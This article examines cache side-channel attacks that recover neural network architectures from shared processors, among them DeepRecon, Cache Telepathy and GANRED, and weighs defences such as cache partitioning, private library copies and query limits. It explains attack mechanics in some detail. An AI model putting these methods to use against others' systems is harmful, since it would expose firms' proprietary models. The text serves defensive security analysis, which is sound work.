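# Defences against cache-based reverse engineering of neural networks, and whether the problem is unsolved

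## How a shared cache reveals the structure of a neural network

A neural network is a program that passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with stored numbers called weights, and its output becomes the input of a later layer. The network's architecture consists of the number of layers, their types and sizes, and the connections between them. Engineers choose the architecture before training sets the weights.

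When a neural network runs on a processor that strangers' programs also use, one of those programs can sometimes infer the network's architecture without reading the network's memory. It does this by timing its own use of the cache, a small store of fast memory that the programs on a processor share. Security researchers call the program that runs the secret network the victim, and the program that tries to learn about it the attacker. Two research groups showed in 2018 that such attacks work on neural networks, and both suggested defences.

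### Why the architecture is worth hiding

A network's architecture largely determines its accuracy and speed, and no single design suits every task, so finding a good one takes a lot of work. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a security researcher writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, treats a finished network as intellectual property, the product of years of research and training runs that can cost more than $100 million. He adds that most applications now use some version of an existing design, such as GPT or Llama. For those applications, the secret is mostly which design they use.

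Knowing the architecture also makes other attacks cheaper. An attacker who can query a network can train a substitute on its answers, obtaining weights that behave much like the originals. The attacker must choose an architecture for the substitute, and a wrong guess wastes a training run. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas estimate the expense in *Cache Telepathy* (2020). At two days of GPU time per candidate and about $3 an hour, trying 16 architectures costs about $2,000 and trying 512 costs about $74,000. An attacker who knows nothing about the architecture faces trillions of candidates or more, too many to train on any budget.

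Sometimes the attacker can skip most of the training. Many developers take a public, pretrained network and retrain only its last few layers. An attacker who recognises the pretrained original can download the weights that the developer left unchanged, as Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks*.

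In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the victim network's training data. The usual method is to train several networks with the victim's architecture on known data, learn how their outputs differ between records they were trained on and records they were not, and look for the same pattern in the victim's outputs. Networks with the wrong architecture would produce misleading patterns.

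Adversarial examples are inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them. An example that fools one network often fools another that does the same task, so an attacker can prepare it on a substitute network. Hong and colleagues describe how an attacker who knows a malware detector's architecture can test files offline on a copy, rather than risk discovery by testing file after file against the detector itself.

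### Caches, and two ways of watching them

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches. It moves data in units called lines, often of 64 bytes. Each line can be stored in only one small group of cache slots, called a set, and the slots in a set are called ways. Yarom and Falkner's *FLUSH+RELOAD* (2014) describes a four-core Intel chip. Each core has small private caches, and the cores share a last-level cache (LLC) of 6 megabytes with 12 ways per set, which works out at 8,192 sets. This LLC also holds a copy of everything in the private caches, so a line that leaves the LLC leaves every cache on the chip. An attacker on one core can therefore disturb and observe what a victim on another core has cached.

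The processor prevents one program from reading another's private memory, but it does not hide how long a read takes. On that Intel chip, Yarom and Falkner measured about 44 clock cycles for a read from the nearest cache and 270 to 290 for nearly all reads from main memory. A program that times its own reads can easily tell the two apart.

Flush+Reload requires memory that the attacker and the victim share. Such memory is common because operating systems keep a single copy of a software library for all the programs that use it. The attacker removes one line of the library from the cache, waits, and times a read of that line. A fast read means some other process, presumably the victim, used the line in the meantime. If the line holds code for a convolution (a common operation in image recognition), the attacker learns that the victim just computed one. The method is precise, except that it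 can miss an access by the victim that coincides with the attacker's own read.

Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. For example, the attacker can fill a cache set with four ways by reading four of its own lines, A1 to A4. If the victim then reads a line V that belongs to the same set, the processor has to discard one of the attacker's lines to make room.

| Moment | Way 1 | Way 2 | Way 3 | Way 4 |
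|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has filled the set | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
| Victim has read V | A1 | V | A3 | A4 |
| Attacker reads A1 to A4 again | fast | slow | fast | fast |

If the victim had not used the set, all four reads would have been fast. The attacker learns less this way than from Flush+Reload because many lines of memory belong to each set, and an access to any of them would have had the same effect. The signal is also noisier, and Yan and colleagues attribute much of this to the processor's unpredictable choice of which line to discard. The victim's line can survive several rounds of refilling, and each round then looks like a new access.

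But the technique works in far more places. Liu, Yarom and colleagues (2015) carried it out on the LLC, across cores and between virtual machines (the isolated systems that cloud customers rent), in *Last-level cache side-channel attacks are practical*. *SLAC* (2026), a study of Apple's chips, still ranks it as the most widely applicable technique of its type. The attacker repeats either measurement while the victim runs to build a cache trace, a record of hits and misses over time.

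### Why running a network leaves such a clear trace

A network's layers run in a fixed order, and each type of layer calls its own routines in the software library, so the sequence of calls reveals the types of layers and their order. Layer sizes are harder to recover, but they also leak, because most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication and a layer's size determines the dimensions of its matrices.

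The simple case is a fully connected layer, in which every input number influences every output number. For a batch of $B$ inputs, the library multiplies a $B \times N_i$ matrix of inputs by an $N_i \times N_{i+1}$ matrix of weights, where $N_i$ is the number of neurons in layer $i$. Each layer takes one matrix multiplication, and the neuron counts are the dimensions of the weight matrix.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Suppose it has $D_{i+1}$ filters, each $R$ pixels wide and high, and that the incoming image has $D_i$ channels, as a colour photograph has three. Libraries commonly write each filter as a row of one matrix and each patch of the image as a column of another:

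$$(D_{i+1} \times D_i R^2)\cdot(D_i R^2 \times WH) = D_{i+1} \times WH$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the output. The number of rows in the first matrix is the number of filters. The attacker can also work out the filter width, because $D_i$ equals the number of filters in the previous layer, which the attacker already knows. If the second matrix has 576 rows and the previous layer had 64 filters, then $576/64 = 9$ and the filters are 3 by 3.

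The cache reveals these dimensions because the generalised matrix multiplication (GEMM) routines in fast libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache and work through the blocks in nested loops. With blocks of $P$ rows, a matrix of $m$ rows takes $\lceil m/P \rceil$ rounds. The block sizes are public constants in the open-source library OpenBLAS, and Yan and colleagues worked them out by experiment for Intel's closed-source MKL. An attacker can therefore find $m$ to within a block or so by counting rounds in the trace, then narrow it further using the length of the shorter final rounds. For small matrices, where a dimension is no more than about twice the block size, the trace gives only a range for that dimension.

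The cache trace reveals almost nothing about a network's weights, because the processor performs the same multiplications in the same order whether a weight is 0.1 or 0.7. Hong and colleagues tested this on TensorFlow, Google's neural network library, by varying the weights and inputs while a tool recorded which lines of code ran. The lines used for matrix multiplication were the same regardless of the data. The researchers suspect that this is a general limit on cache attacks that monitor a network's instructions.

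Later work has not overturned them. According to Computer Architecture Today, no existing side channel recovers weights reliably at the scale of modern networks, although researchers have used physical measurements to recover the weights of simple networks on small devices. But Rakin expects coarser facts, such as the proportion of weights that are zero, to leak more easily as software uses shortcuts that depend on them.

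Other steps in a network can depend on data, and those steps leak. A language model starts by looking up each fragment of text in a table, and the fragment determines which row it reads. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs users' prompts from these look-ups, with an average similarity score of 94.8% to the originals. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs the text that locally run models produce. Both attacks are serious for users' privacy, but they recover only text, not the model's weights.

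### DeepRecon

DeepRecon, a 2018 attack by Hong and colleagues, applies Flush+Reload to ten TensorFlow functions. Eight each correspond to one kind of operation, such as convolution or pooling (which shrinks an image), and the other two mark queries and training updates. The attacker and victim ran as ordinary user programs under the same operating system on an Intel laptop processor. The attacker never queried the network.

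The attack targeted public image classifiers, including members of the VGG and ResNet families, whose names give their number of layers. After watching a single forward pass (one input going through the network once), the attacker had nearly correct counts of each operation. The average error was 1.1 out of 62 operations for VGG19 and 2.3 out of 173 for ResNet50 according to the paper's table, but 2.6 and 3.1 according to its text. According to the abstract, the attack reconstructed VGG19 and ResNet50, but the step-by-step reconstructions in the paper are of ResNet50 and VGG16.

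In those reconstructions, the attacker used the pooling steps to divide the sequence into blocks and matched each block to the standard ones of the network's family. This test was fairly easy for the attacker, who could recognise a familiar block despite a stray error in the trace. That would probably not be possible with a truly novel design.

The raw counts were much less accurate for some other networks. For ResNet101, the attacker counted about 99 merge operations, but the network has 32. Counts from repeated observations of each network still formed a cluster distinct from those of the other networks, which is enough to recognise a known network. A simple classifier trained on 650 observations told 13 networks apart with 90% accuracy on average and made no errors in its best test.

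DeepRecon recovers the number, types and order of the layers, but not the number of filters or neurons in each layer, which an attacker needs to copy the network faithfully.

### Cache Telepathy

Yan and colleagues obtain those sizes by monitoring the GEMM routines. They tested both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe against VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on a four-core Intel workstation with an 8-megabyte LLC. Where the trace gave only a range, they used the fact that the layers have to fit together. For example, one dimension in ResNet-50 was 784, but the trace showed only that it was between 524 and 1,536. They had estimated the corresponding dimension of the previous layer at 3,072. Pooling divides this number by a perfect square, and 4 is the only one that gives a result within the range.

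An attacker can find shortcuts, the connections in ResNet that skip over layers, by looking for unusually long pauses between multiplications, because merging two outputs takes extra time. This did not work in the last two of ResNet-50's four modules, where the operations were too quick.

The result is a list of candidate architectures. Its length depends on the library and on the technique:

| Network | Library | Candidates before the attack | Left by Flush+Reload | Left by Prime+Probe |
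|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | OpenBLAS | over 5.4 × 10¹² | 16 | 16 |
| VGG-16 | MKL | over 5.4 × 10¹² | 64 | 1,936 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenBLAS | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 512 | 512 |
| ResNet-50 | MKL | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 6,144 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Yan and colleagues published these figures at the USENIX Security conference in August 2020. Readers may have seen a larger reduction for VGG-16 elsewhere, from over 4 × 10³⁵ candidates to 16. That figure comes from the preprint, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), which counted all 16 layers of the network. The published version counts only the five layers that differ from one another. Each has 352 possible configurations (32 filter counts times 11 filter sizes), which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², candidates. The smaller baseline is fairer because the 16 remaining candidates also cover only those five layers. The baseline for ResNet-50 barely changed, from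 5.8 × 10⁴⁶ to a rounded 6 × 10⁴⁶.

The baselines are conservative in one respect, since they are calculated as if the attacker already knew the number and types of layers. Yan and colleagues also assume that the number of filters is a multiple of 64, which favours the attack because it lets them round away small measurement errors. That assumption holds for VGG and ResNet, but if a firm chose other filter counts, the attacker would be left with more candidate architectures.

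The Prime+Probe column is new in the 2020 version. The preprint stated that Prime+Probe was as accurate as Flush+Reload but reported architecture results only for Flush+Reload. The claim was correct for OpenBLAS. However, MKL handles small matrices with a different, single-loop routine that Prime+Probe could not track, which leaves far too many candidate architectures for ResNet-50 for an attacker to train. Most of the excess comes from one module with small matrices; without it, the count falls to 41,472.

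Cache Telepathy works only if the multiplications happen on the CPU. Hong and colleagues argue that DeepRecon would also work when a GPU does the arithmetic, because the TensorFlow functions it monitors still run on the CPU, but their experiments do not include a GPU. Both groups ran the attacker and victim on one machine under the same operating system, so neither had to get its program onto the same physical machine as a stranger's in a commercial cloud. Yan and colleagues rely on earlier research for that step, which is called co-location.

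Later attacks relax some of the other requirements. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes DeepCache, which uses Prime+Probe against networks compiled into standalone optimised programs. The attacker has no access to a shared library or the network's code, and instead trains a model to split the trace into layers and match each piece against a reference database.

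## The claim that no effective countermeasure exists

In November 2020, Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava published a third attack of this kind in *GANRED*. They wrote that there "has not been an effective countermeasure" to such attacks.

Their own attack, GANRED, helps to explain why they thought so. It uses only the victim's overall cache trace, whereas in DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy the attacker monitors particular pieces of library code and so has to know that code. *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2022) explains that the GANRED attacker records the victim's trace, then builds a second network and tries to make it produce the same trace. The root-mean-square error between the two traces shows how close the copy is. The name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations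 and another evaluates them, although GANRED uses only an error formula for the evaluation. Liu and Srivastava recovered the exact structure of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and of three VGG networks.

### The argument of 2020

Liu and Srivastava argued by elimination. They considered several protections and gave a reason to reject each.

- **Limiting queries.** A service can cap the number of questions a customer asks, which hampers anyone who trains a substitute on the answers. But the cache trace comes from the victim's computation, and the victim computes whenever any customer uses it. The DeepRecon attacker never sent a query.
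- **Unsharing memory.** Giving every program its own copy of the library stops Flush+Reload but not Prime+Probe, as Yan and colleagues had pointed out in 2018.
- **Hiding the code.** An attacker who cannot read the library does not know which lines to monitor. In GANRED, the attacker does not need to know.
- **Encrypted computation.** Some cryptographic methods let a computer process data without decrypting them. Liu and Srivastava rejected these as too slow.
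- **Enclaves.** An enclave is a region of memory that the processor closes off even to the operating system. The enclave's data still pass through the shared cache and leave a trace there.

All five objections are reasonable, but they are of two types. The objection to encrypted computation is its overhead, which could fall, and it leaves open whether the method would hide an architecture. The other four objections are that the trace survives the defence, which lower overhead would not fix.

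### What Liu and Srivastava left out

Liu and Srivastava argued by elimination that no effective countermeasure exists, but their argument is incomplete because they did not examine defences that change how programs share the cache. Yan and colleagues had already proposed two kinds of such defence.

One countermeasure is cache partitioning. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology can assign different ways of the last-level cache to different applications. In a set with four ways, the attacker might get two and the victim the other two, so the victim's data could never push out the attacker's. Yan and colleagues warned that the partition would have to protect both code and data, and that the matrix library would need smaller blocks to fit its share of the cache. They expected some loss of speed but thought it was probably acceptable.

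The other defence is a cache designed to resist spying. The 2018 preprint of *Cache Telepathy* names four such designs: PLCache, Random Fill Cache, SHARP and SecDCP. Yan and colleagues expected designs like these to mitigate their attack with a moderate slowdown, if manufacturers adopted them. They still suggested partitioning in the final paper, three months before GANRED appeared.

This doesn't show that the 2020 claim was false. Yan and colleagues' expectation was an informed guess. They reported no test of their attack against any of these defences, and two of the three researchers had helped to design SHARP. But Liu and Srivastava gave reasons only for the narrower claim that none of the protections they considered was effective.

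### What later surveys concluded

Liu and Srivastava also wrote the 2022 survey, with six others, and its conclusion about caches is nearly the opposite of their earlier one. Liu and colleagues write that many general cache defences also prevent the reverse engineering of neural networks, and call them "directly applicable against DNN-focused attacks" (a DNN is a deep neural network). They sort these defences into three groups: detecting the attack, isolating programs from one another in the cache, and denying the attacker a precise clock.

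The verdict changed because the survey covers general cache security, where most work on isolation and clock schemes had taken place, and not because new defences had been invented. Every such scheme it cites dates from between 2005 and 2017, so all were available to Liu and Srivastava in 2020.

Liu and colleagues also find that some types of attack still have no countermeasure, but these do not seem to be cache attacks. Their survey describes defences for caches, memory traffic, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. It describes none for an attack in which one user spies on another as a shared GPU switches between them, or for an attack that relies on the network's total running time.

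More recent surveys do not settle the matter. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) covers accelerators, which are chips designed for neural networks, and refers readers elsewhere for the security of ordinary processors. Mengjia Yan, the first author of *Cache Telepathy*, co-wrote it. The survey says that many hardware leaks follow from inherent characteristics of a design and "cannot be simply removed", but it also reviews defences at length.

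*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) covers CPU caches. The defences it lists are partitioning the cache, changing where it stores each address, adding decoy memory accesses, and detecting attacks as they happen. Its table of overheads mostly gives directions of change, such as higher latency or lower performance, with no measured amounts. It concludes that "significant gaps still remain" in protection, but this refers to all hardware side channels together.

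Both surveys that cover caches also contain statements that don't fit how the attacks work. According to the 2026 survey, changing where the cache stores each address neutralises both Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload. This should make Prime+Probe harder, because the attacker has to find lines that compete with the victim's. But it should not stop Flush+Reload, because the attacker requests a shared line by its address and the processor finds it wherever it is stored. The 2022 survey states that Cache Telepathy fails if programs do not share libraries, but the Prime+Probe version of the attack needs no shared memory. The surveys are useful lists of what researchers have proposed, but their conclusions about what works still need to be tested.

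### Five meanings of "no countermeasure"

People who say that a problem has no countermeasure can mean at least five different things.

| Statement | What would refute it | If it is true, is the problem unsolved? |
|---|---|---|
| No one has proposed a defence | A single proposal | Yes |
| No defence is effective against the known attacks | One defence that stops all of them | Yes |
| No defence is effective against an adaptive attacker | One defence that survives attacks designed around it | Yes |
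| No defence is affordable | One defence at a price that operators would pay | Yes, for most operators |
| No one has deployed a defence | One defence in everyday use | No |

The claim that no one had proposed a defence was false well before 2020. Whether a defence is effective against the known attacks depends on which attacks the tester includes. For example, unsharing memory stops DeepRecon but not GANRED. Stopping an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and redesigns the attack around it, is a higher standard. It is the right one for a valuable secret, since someone prepared to spend weeks on an attack will also study the defence.

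Whether a defence is affordable depends on the operator. A cloud provider could give each customer a separate machine, so that an attacker would share no cache with the victim. Yan and colleagues call this solution extreme because of the lost throughput. That may be true for a provider that runs thousands of small networks, but a firm that has spent $100 million training one network could consider it a modest expense.

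A problem can be solved even if operators have not deployed the solution. They may be unaware of the risk or think the defence is not worth the trouble. Their networks are still exposed, so deployment matters a great deal in judging whether a particular service is safe.

The problem is solved for shared machines only if a single defence both withstands adaptive attackers and has low enough overhead to be usable. "Unsolved" is most useful when it means that no such defence exists. Different defences can refute the statements about adaptive attackers and overhead separately without solving the problem. A separate machine defeats even an adaptive attacker on the cache but is expensive, while an unshared library still leaks, although it needs little more than some extra memory.

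The five statements describe what people have built, tested and bought so far, and none of them would show that the problem is unsolvable. That would require a proof that every possible defence either leaks or is too slow or expensive, and the separate machine already shows that leakage is avoidable. It is also avoidable in principle on a shared machine. If every network performed the same operations as the largest one, with dummy work to fill the gaps, their traces would look alike, but small networks would run as slowly as the largest. No one cited here has proved a minimum overhead for hiding an architecture on a shared machine.

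### Measuring what a defence leaves

Many defences remove part of the signal. What a cache trace still reveals about the architecture once a defence is in place is the residual leakage, and one way to measure it is in bits. If an attacker gives each possible architecture $a$ a probability $p(a)$, the attacker's uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

If all $N$ candidates are equally likely, this simplifies to $\log_2 N$, and each bit of leakage halves the number of candidates.

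The preprint of *Cache Telepathy* gives VGG-16 about 4 × 10³⁵ possible architectures before the attack and 16 after it. In bits, that is a drop from about 118 to 4, so the trace supplied 114 bits. (With the published paper's fairer baseline of 5.4 × 10¹², the drop is from about 42 bits to 4.) Now imagine a defence that blurs the trace so that 2⁶⁰ candidates remain, or about 10¹⁸:

| Situation | Candidates left | Uncertainty | Leakage |
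|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 4 × 10³⁵ | 118 bits | 0 bits |
| Trace without a defence | 16 | 4 bits | 114 bits |
| Trace with the imaginary defence | about 10¹⁸ | 60 bits | 58 bits |

The defence removes only about half of the leakage, leaving 58 bits. It still looks excellent when measured by the cost of training every candidate, which would exceed 10²⁰ dollars at the prices in *Cache Telepathy* ($144 per candidate).

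Yan and colleagues' calculation treats every combination of filter sizes and filter counts as equally likely, but real networks mostly come from a few known families. Nearly all the combinations they counted are networks that no engineer would build, with filter sizes that vary at random from layer to layer.

Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 90% chance that the victim uses one of 13 public networks, each equally likely, and a 10% chance that it uses anything else on the full list. (Thirteen is the number that Hong and colleagues' classifier learned to tell apart.) The attacker's uncertainty before seeing any trace is now

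$$0.47 + 0.9 \times \log_2 13 + 0.1 \times 118 \approx 16 \text{ bits},$$

where 0.47 is the uncertainty about whether the network is public at all.

Suppose also that the victim is running VGG-16, and that the blurred trace fits 10¹⁸ architectures, of which VGG-16 is the only public one. VGG-16 started with a probability of $0.9/13$, or about 7%. The others had a combined probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, because the 10% was spread over 4 × 10³⁵ possibilities. The odds in favour of VGG-16 are therefore more than 10¹⁷ to 1. The attacker guesses it first and is right, even though the defence leaves 10¹⁸ architectures that fit the trace.

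An attacker may not need the trace, since training all 13 public networks would cost about $1,900 at the same prices. A defence can't prevent that, but it can keep the trace from making the choice easier. A good test of a defence for standard networks is therefore how often an attacker picks the right one from a list of known designs. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 13, or about 8%. Hong and colleagues averaged 90% with no defence in place.

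Researchers who attack accelerators already use this kind of prior knowledge. Lee and colleagues report that attackers who recover an architecture imperfectly can reach an accuracy similar to the original network's by combining the result with typical design choices and some fine-tuning. They call the attacker's prior knowledge a key component of any threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do).

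The candidate count is more informative for a new design, because the attacker has no list to choose from. Even then, it probably overstates the attacker's difficulty, since engineers tend to build new networks from familiar blocks.

### Why the attacker in a test should know the defence

The easiest way to test a new defence is to run an old attack against it, but a failed attack may show only that the attacker expected a different trace.

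There is good reason to be cautious about defences for neural networks. In 2021 Chabanne and colleagues proposed Telepathic Headache, which randomises the order of the steps in matrix multiplication to protect networks against Cache Telepathy. Liu and colleagues agree that it does, but say it cannot mitigate attacks such as GANRED, which do not depend on the multiplication routine. Other developers obfuscate a network, altering its operations and running time while preserving what it computes. *NeuroUnlock* (2022) presents an attack aimed specifically at obfuscated networks.

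*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed case in its study of MACPruning, a defence that protects a network's weights from an attacker who measures a chip's power consumption. The chip randomly skips some of the less important multiplications in the network's first layer, so the timing differs between runs and the attacker cannot line up the measurements to compare them. According to the original analysis by Ding and colleagues, the number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially.

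That analysis did not account for how the program decides whether it may skip a multiplication. The program first checks whether the weight is important, then takes a different branch of the code depending on the result. Casalino and colleagues found that each branch left a distinct pattern in the power measurements. They used the patterns to sort the multiplications into important, unimportant and skipped, then cut out the measurements for the important ones and joined them together so that they lined up again. On a small network running on a microcontroller, they targeted the first eight weights of each neuron in the first layer and recovered 96% of the important ones.

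Casalino and colleagues also argue that rewriting the program without branches would not fix the defence, because the choice of what to skip would still depend on which weights matter. They tested their attack only on their own version of the defence, written from the published description, because Ding and colleagues had not released their code. The experiment also concerns power and weights, so it provides no direct evidence about any cache defence. But the same mistake is easy to make with caches. A designer who adds decoy memory accesses might calculate how badly they confuse an attacker who treats every access as real, whereas an adaptive attacker would first try to identify the decoys.

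In a fair test of a cache defence, the attacker would therefore have the defence's code and could run known networks under the defence to learn what their altered traces look like. The attacker could also observe the same victim repeatedly, since noise that changes from run to run may average out. A defence that passes could still fail against a more inventive attacker, so a pass is stronger evidence if the testers tried hard to break the defence.

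Partitioning needs a different test because, if it works completely, the victim's activity never affects the attacker's part of the cache, and the attacker has no trace to reinterpret. Testers should look for anything the victim and the attacker still share.

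## Restricting queries and removing shared memory

Two of the protections that Liu and Srivastava rejected add little overhead and are already in use. A service can restrict the queries its customers send to a network, and an operating system can stop programs from sharing memory. Each measure stops a real attack on neural networks, but neither stops an attacker who uses Prime+Probe while other customers keep the network busy.

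### Limiting and monitoring queries

Many companies sell access to a network through a prediction interface, where a customer sends an input, receives the network's output and usually pays per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how thieves use these interfaces for model extraction, in which they train a substitute on the network's answers. Early answers help the thief choose more informative inputs later, so the thief needs fewer queries in total.

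A provider can make this harder by limiting access, slightly altering the outputs, or monitoring queries for suspicious patterns. PRADA, one such monitor, raises an alarm when one customer's inputs are distributed differently from those of ordinary users, as they tend to be when a program has generated them to probe a network. Zhao and colleagues note that providers have to trade protection against quality of service, since the limits and altered outputs also affect honest customers.

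These measures do not stop leakage through the cache, because the attacker can wait for other people's queries. In Hong and colleagues' malware-detector example, the attacker persuades the computer's user to install a browser add-on, which records cache activity while the detector examines files as usual. A query monitor would detect nothing unusual, because every query is genuine.

A cache attacker who does send queries would also be hard to catch, since almost any input produces the same trace. Liu, Yuan and colleagues point out in *DeepCache* (2024) that even random noise would work. A detector like PRADA might flag noise, but the attacker could send ordinary photographs instead.

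The attacker doesn't need many runs either. In the GANRED experiment, Liu and Srivastava recorded 50 traces of each network. If each run yields one trace, a service that answers one query a minute provides enough runs within an hour, no matter who sends the queries. To prevent this, a provider would have to cap the total number of queries from all customers so low that the service would be almost useless.

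Query limits still help protect the weights. In the procedure that Yan and colleagues describe, the attacker collects the network's answers once and reuses them to train a substitute with each candidate architecture. The cache attack reduces the number of substitutes to train, but not the number of answers the attacker needs. Strict limits could therefore keep the weights secret even if the attacker learns the architecture, unless the weights come from a public network that the attacker can download.

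### Turning off memory sharing

Programs come to share memory in two ways. First, an operating system keeps a single copy of a library for all the programs that use it. Second, the operating system, or the software that runs a cloud's virtual machines, can search memory for pages (blocks typically 4 kilobytes long) with identical contents and merge them, even if they belong to different customers. This is called page de-duplication. Yan and colleagues used it to share the matrix library in the Flush+Reload version of Cache Telepathy.

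Turning off de-duplication stops customers in different virtual machines from sharing memory, but two programs under the same operating system will still share a library unless each gets a private copy. DeepRecon's attacker and victim ran under the same operating system, so to stop DeepRecon, an operator would also have to provide private copies.

Once the attacker and victim have separate copies of the convolution code, Flush+Reload fails. The attacker can still remove its own copy from the cache, but the victim's convolutions no longer bring that copy back, so the attacker's timed read is always slow. Knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker, because the two programs no longer share a cache line.

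Giving each customer a separate copy of a library uses more memory. If 20 customers on one machine use a 300-megabyte library, separate copies take up 6 gigabytes, compared with 0.3 for a shared one. A large server has room for this, but a provider that packs hundreds of small customers onto each machine would notice the difference.

Many clouds may have already disabled de-duplication, but it is hard to tell how many. In the 2018 preprint of *Cache Telepathy*, Yan and colleagues wrote that public clouds widely use it. In the 2020 version, they wrote that most providers disable it for security. They support the first statement with a paper on hardware for merging pages and the second with advice from VMware, a maker of virtual machine software, but neither source appears to count how many providers use de-duplication.

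Private copies don't prevent Prime+Probe, because the victim's copy still competes with the attacker's data for space in the cache.

An attacker who has to switch from Flush+Reload to Prime+Probe may lose some precision. Yan and colleagues tested Cache Telepathy with both methods, which gives a rough measure of the loss. The next table converts their candidate counts into bits of remaining uncertainty, assuming all candidates are equally likely, and into the cost of training them all at $144 each.

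| Network and library | Uncertainty after Flush+Reload | Uncertainty after Prime+Probe | Training cost after Flush+Reload | Training cost after Prime+Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, OpenBLAS | 4 bits | 4 bits | $2,300 | $2,300 |
| ResNet-50, OpenBLAS | 9 bits | 9 bits | $74,000 | $74,000 |
| VGG-16, MKL | 6 bits | 10.9 bits | $9,200 | $279,000 |
| ResNet-50, MKL | 12.6 bits | 52.3 bits | $885,000 | about $8 × 10¹⁷ |

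Forcing the attacker to switch to Prime+Probe does not protect a victim that uses OpenBLAS. Prime+Probe is noisier, but matrix multiplication is so regular that Yan and colleagues could remove most of the noise. The code they monitored runs in a tight loop, so a real call appears as a long cluster of cache misses, and the calls recur at steady intervals. They discarded clusters that were too short or came at the wrong time.

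In theory, the gain for ResNet-50 with MKL is very large, but it depends on MKL's special routine for small matrices, so an operator can't count on it with another library or against a better attack. The figure in bits also overstates the protection of a well-known network, because an attacker would guess that network first.

### The dispute over Cache Telepathy

Sources disagree on whether private copies stop the Prime+Probe version of Cache Telepathy. Yan and colleagues write that Prime+Probe is more practical than Flush+Reload because it does not require page sharing. The papers on the two later attacks describe Cache Telepathy differently.

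A 2020 University of Maryland news item about GANRED, *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award*, says that earlier cache attacks on neural networks relied on analysing library code "that must be shared between the attacker and the victim in the main memory". Liu, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Cache Telepathy can use Prime+Probe but write that it "still requires shared GEMM functions". Their comparison of attacks lists shared memory among Cache Telepathy's requirements, but only a shared cache for GANRED.

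Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "shared". Two programs can share a page, so that both read the same physical memory, or they can share only the code and run it from separate copies. Of the two techniques, only Flush+Reload needs a shared page.

The Prime+Probe version of Cache Telepathy depends on the victim running code that the attacker has studied. The attacker has to know which routines to monitor and what sequence of calls to expect for a matrix of a given size. Yan and colleagues state this as an assumption and consider it realistic because the popular frameworks and most of the matrix libraries are public, and they reverse engineered MKL themselves. An attacker can do all of this analysis on a separate copy of the library.

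The one step a shared page would make easier is finding the cache sets that hold the victim's copy of the monitored routines. With a shared page, attackers can read the line directly and see which of their own lines compete with it. Without one, they have to search the cache for sets with the right pattern of activity. Liu, Yarom and colleagues did this in 2015 to attack encryption software in another virtual machine without shared memory.

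Yan and colleagues say they located the cache sets of two library instructions and built groups of competing cache lines with the 2015 method. They don't say how they located the sets, or whether they turned off page sharing for the Prime+Probe runs. Their attacker and victim ran under one operating system, where a shared library would have been available by default. Earlier research supports their claim that the attack works without shared pages, but they did not clearly demonstrate it on a neural network.

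Yan and colleagues are probably right that private copies of OpenBLAS would not stop Cache Telepathy. Their critics are also right that the attacker needs to know the library's code, so a library the attacker has never seen would be a bigger obstacle, at least to this attack.

### How GANRED works

The dispute matters less in practice because of GANRED, an attack that needs neither a shared page nor any analysis of the library. The attacker imitates the victim's trace one layer at a time.

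The method works because a network finishes its first layer before it starts the second, so the beginning of the victim's trace depends only on the first layer. The attacker builds a one-layer network for each plausible first layer, runs it, and compares its trace with the victim's from the beginning. The attacker keeps the layer whose trace matches longest, adds each plausible second layer to it in turn, and so on to the end of the network.

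The following invented example shows the first step. Each number is the count of cache misses that the attacker sees in one short interval.

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Match lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 | |
| Candidate with 32 filters | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 intervals |
| Candidate with 64 filters | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 6 intervals |
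| Candidate with 96 filters | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 6 intervals |

The victim's first layer has 64 filters and takes six intervals. A candidate layer with 32 filters finishes too early and is ruled out. A candidate with 96 filters matches for all six intervals, just as the correct 64-filter candidate does, because the victim's second layer doesn't begin until the seventh. But the 96-filter candidate takes longer to run, and Liu and Srivastava also check running times to reject false matches.

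Real traces are much noisier, since other programs use the cache too and the attacker's measurements are imprecise. Liu and Srivastava therefore averaged 50 traces of each network. If the errors in different traces are independent, this reduces the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven.

The attacker doesn't have to train these trial networks, because the weights hardly affect the trace, whereas Cache Telepathy requires the attacker to train each remaining candidate to find out which is right.

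Liu and Srivastava, of the University of Maryland, exactly reconstructed AlexNet and the VGG networks using TensorFlow on an Intel i7-7700, a four-core desktop processor with an 8-megabyte, 16-way last-level cache. They suggest that GANRED beats earlier attacks because the overall pattern of memory use contains more information than the calls to a few routines.

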